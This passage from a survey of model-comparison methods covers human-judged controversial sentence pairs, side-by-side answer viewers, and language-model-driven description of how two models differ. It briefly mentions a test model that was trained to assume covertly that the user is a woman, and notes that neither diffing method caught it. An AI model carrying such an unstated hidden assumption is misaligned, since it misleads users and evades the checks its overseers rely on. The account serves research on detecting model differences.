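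The method probably produces part of this disagreement, because a search for texts that suit one model will collect that model's quirks. People rated some of the disputed 25-token texts from 0 (completely bad) to 1 (perfectly good), and the averages were only 0.56 for GPT-2 small's texts and 0.58 for GPT-2 medium's. The subjects that divided the two models included databases and media decoders, which are far from any phenomenon in SyntaxGym. Unlike GLUE, Model-diff has a defined universe of items and a sound way to sample it. But much of that universe is text that nobody would write, so the counts are weak evidence of how well either model handles English.

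### Asking people which model is right

When two models disagree, a researcher needs an outside standard to tell which is better. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) used human judgments as that standard in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They doubted that existing suites would be enough, because GLUE mostly measures how useful a model is for particular tasks, and BLiMP starts from linguistic theory and may miss differences that no theory predicts.

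Golan and colleagues compared nine models, from simple counts of word pairs to GPT-2. One hundred English speakers saw pairs of eight-word sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter. When the pairs were drawn at random from Reddit comments, the models predicted people's choices about equally well. Golan and colleagues then searched for *controversial* pairs, where one model gave a high probability only to the first sentence and another model only to the second. On these pairs, the models differed enough to be ranked. GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, came closest to people's choices, and the model based on word pairs did worst.

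Their results also show that a single disagreement may mean little. GPT-2 gave a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". Another model, ELECTRA, and all ten people who judged the pair had the opposite preference. Vernon Roche is a character in a series of video games, so the name may have appeared often in GPT-2's training text. GPT-2's preference is not evidence that it misunderstood either sentence.

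### Reading answers side by side

Modern chat models write long answers, and developers often compare two models by having a third rate which answer is better. The result is a win rate, which doesn't show why one model's answers were preferred. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built at Google for examining the reasons. Alongside the answers, the tool shows which kinds of prompt each model wins, groups the rating model's reasons into themes, and lists phrases that one model uses far more often than the other. It attracted over 400 users in three months.

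Kahng and colleagues watched six developers use their tool. One developer noticed that their own model had answered a programming question with code alone, while the older model had added an explanation. The developer found the same pattern in several other programming questions and saw that the rater often credited the older model with clear explanations. Other developers started with their own list of bad signs, in effect a small suite. One such sign was "I'm sorry", which often introduces a refusal.

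*LLMbench* (Berry, 2026) presents a similar tool for humanities scholars, which shows word probabilities on top of the text. In Berry's main example, a question about an essay by the novelist Italo Calvino, Gemini 2.0 Flash at one point wrote "concerning", which it had given a probability of 11.76%, although it had given "the" 15.11% and "through" 13.91%. Each word would have led to a different sentence structure, so a reader should not give much weight to the one that appeared.

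Whole answers also vary, with an average word overlap of only 42.4% across five runs of the same prompt through this model. Before attributing a difference to the models, the reader needs to know how much each model's answers vary between runs.

### Having a model describe the differences

Reading thousands of answers is slow, so several teams have a language model do it. In *VibeCheck*, Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o small batches of paired answers from two models and asked for scales on which the models differed, such as from formal to friendly. Two other models then judged where each new pair of answers fell on every scale. Dunlap and colleagues dropped scales that the judges disagreed on too much or that hardly separated the models being compared, and repeated the search on pairs that the existing scales had failed to tell apart.

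In a comparison of Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the scales found in this way were about 80% accurate at identifying which model had written an answer, compared with 72% for ten scales written in advance. The method also found differences that a benchmark score cannot show. On mathematics problems that Llama 3 405B and GPT-4o had both solved correctly, it distinguished their answers 97% of the time, because Llama used more headings and explained each step at greater length.

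A language model asked to find differences between models may report some that do not exist. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, guard against this with a blind test. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes the difference. Another scores how well a new answer fits that description, without knowing which model wrote the answer. If 135 false descriptions were tested at a 5% threshold, about seven would pass by chance, so Pope and colleagues apply a statistical correction for the number of descriptions.

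Pope and colleagues tested the procedure on a known difference by instructing a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one validated description matched the persona, even though the prompts concerned other traits. The researchers see the method as complementary to suites like GLUE, which measure abilities already named, and suggest using its descriptions to decide which targeted tests to run next.

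Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared this general approach with one based on sparse autoencoders, the networks that Bohacek and colleagues used to look for gaps in benchmarks. The two did about equally well. For instance, both found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's. The autoencoder descriptions were more literal and mentioned the characters that draw a table.

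Both approaches also missed some differences. Kempf and colleagues included a model that its developers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither approach detected this, because none of the collected answers stated the assumption. Dunlap and colleagues compared their method with ten differences that people had noticed between ChatGPT's answers and human ones. It missed two: ChatGPT invents facts, and it tends to take questions literally while people infer hidden meanings. The second is much closer to language understanding than most of what the method did find.

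### Shared failures, hidden probabilities and names

Comparing two models can't reveal a mistake that both make. Renduchintala and Bhatia's two versions of GPT-2 Small chose the wrong sentence in 63% and 64% of BLiMP's "It's herself that admires Mary" pairs. Both were therefore wrong on at least a quarter of the pairs, which a search for disagreements would miss.

Golan and colleagues' experiments with altered sentences show both the strength and the weakness of adding a second model. They replaced words in natural sentences to lower one model's probability without lowering the other's. For example, they turned "I need to see how this played out" into "You have to realize is that noise again", which a model based on three-word sequences rated at least as probable as the original. People consistently preferred the natural sentences, even when GPT-2 rated the altered ones at least as probable.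 But the search found each of these mistakes only because another model gave the altered sentence a lower probability than the original.

Comparing probabilities also requires access to them. According to Berry, OpenAI's models and recent Gemini models provided them in April 2026, while Anthropic's Claude models did not. Even when two companies provide probabilities, their models usually divide text into different tokens, so the 26th token of one answer may not correspond to the 26th token of the other. Asking a model to judge a sentence does not solve the problem. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) reached this conclusion by comparing direct measurement with questions such as whether something is "a good sentence of English", using pairs from SyntaxGym and BLiMP.

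Someone still has to decide what counts as a difference between models. Berry points out that when several words have similar probabilities, the text may be at a turning point in an argument or at a choice between near-synonyms, and the probabilities look the same in both cases. When Kempf and colleagues searched for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, they found mainly differences in formatting.

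In the invented example, a reader could describe the ten words as comparative correlatives, as "the" after a comma, or as words in the middle of sentences that begin with "The". Each description leads to a different targeted test, and a reader who had never heard of the comparative correlative might well write the wrong test.
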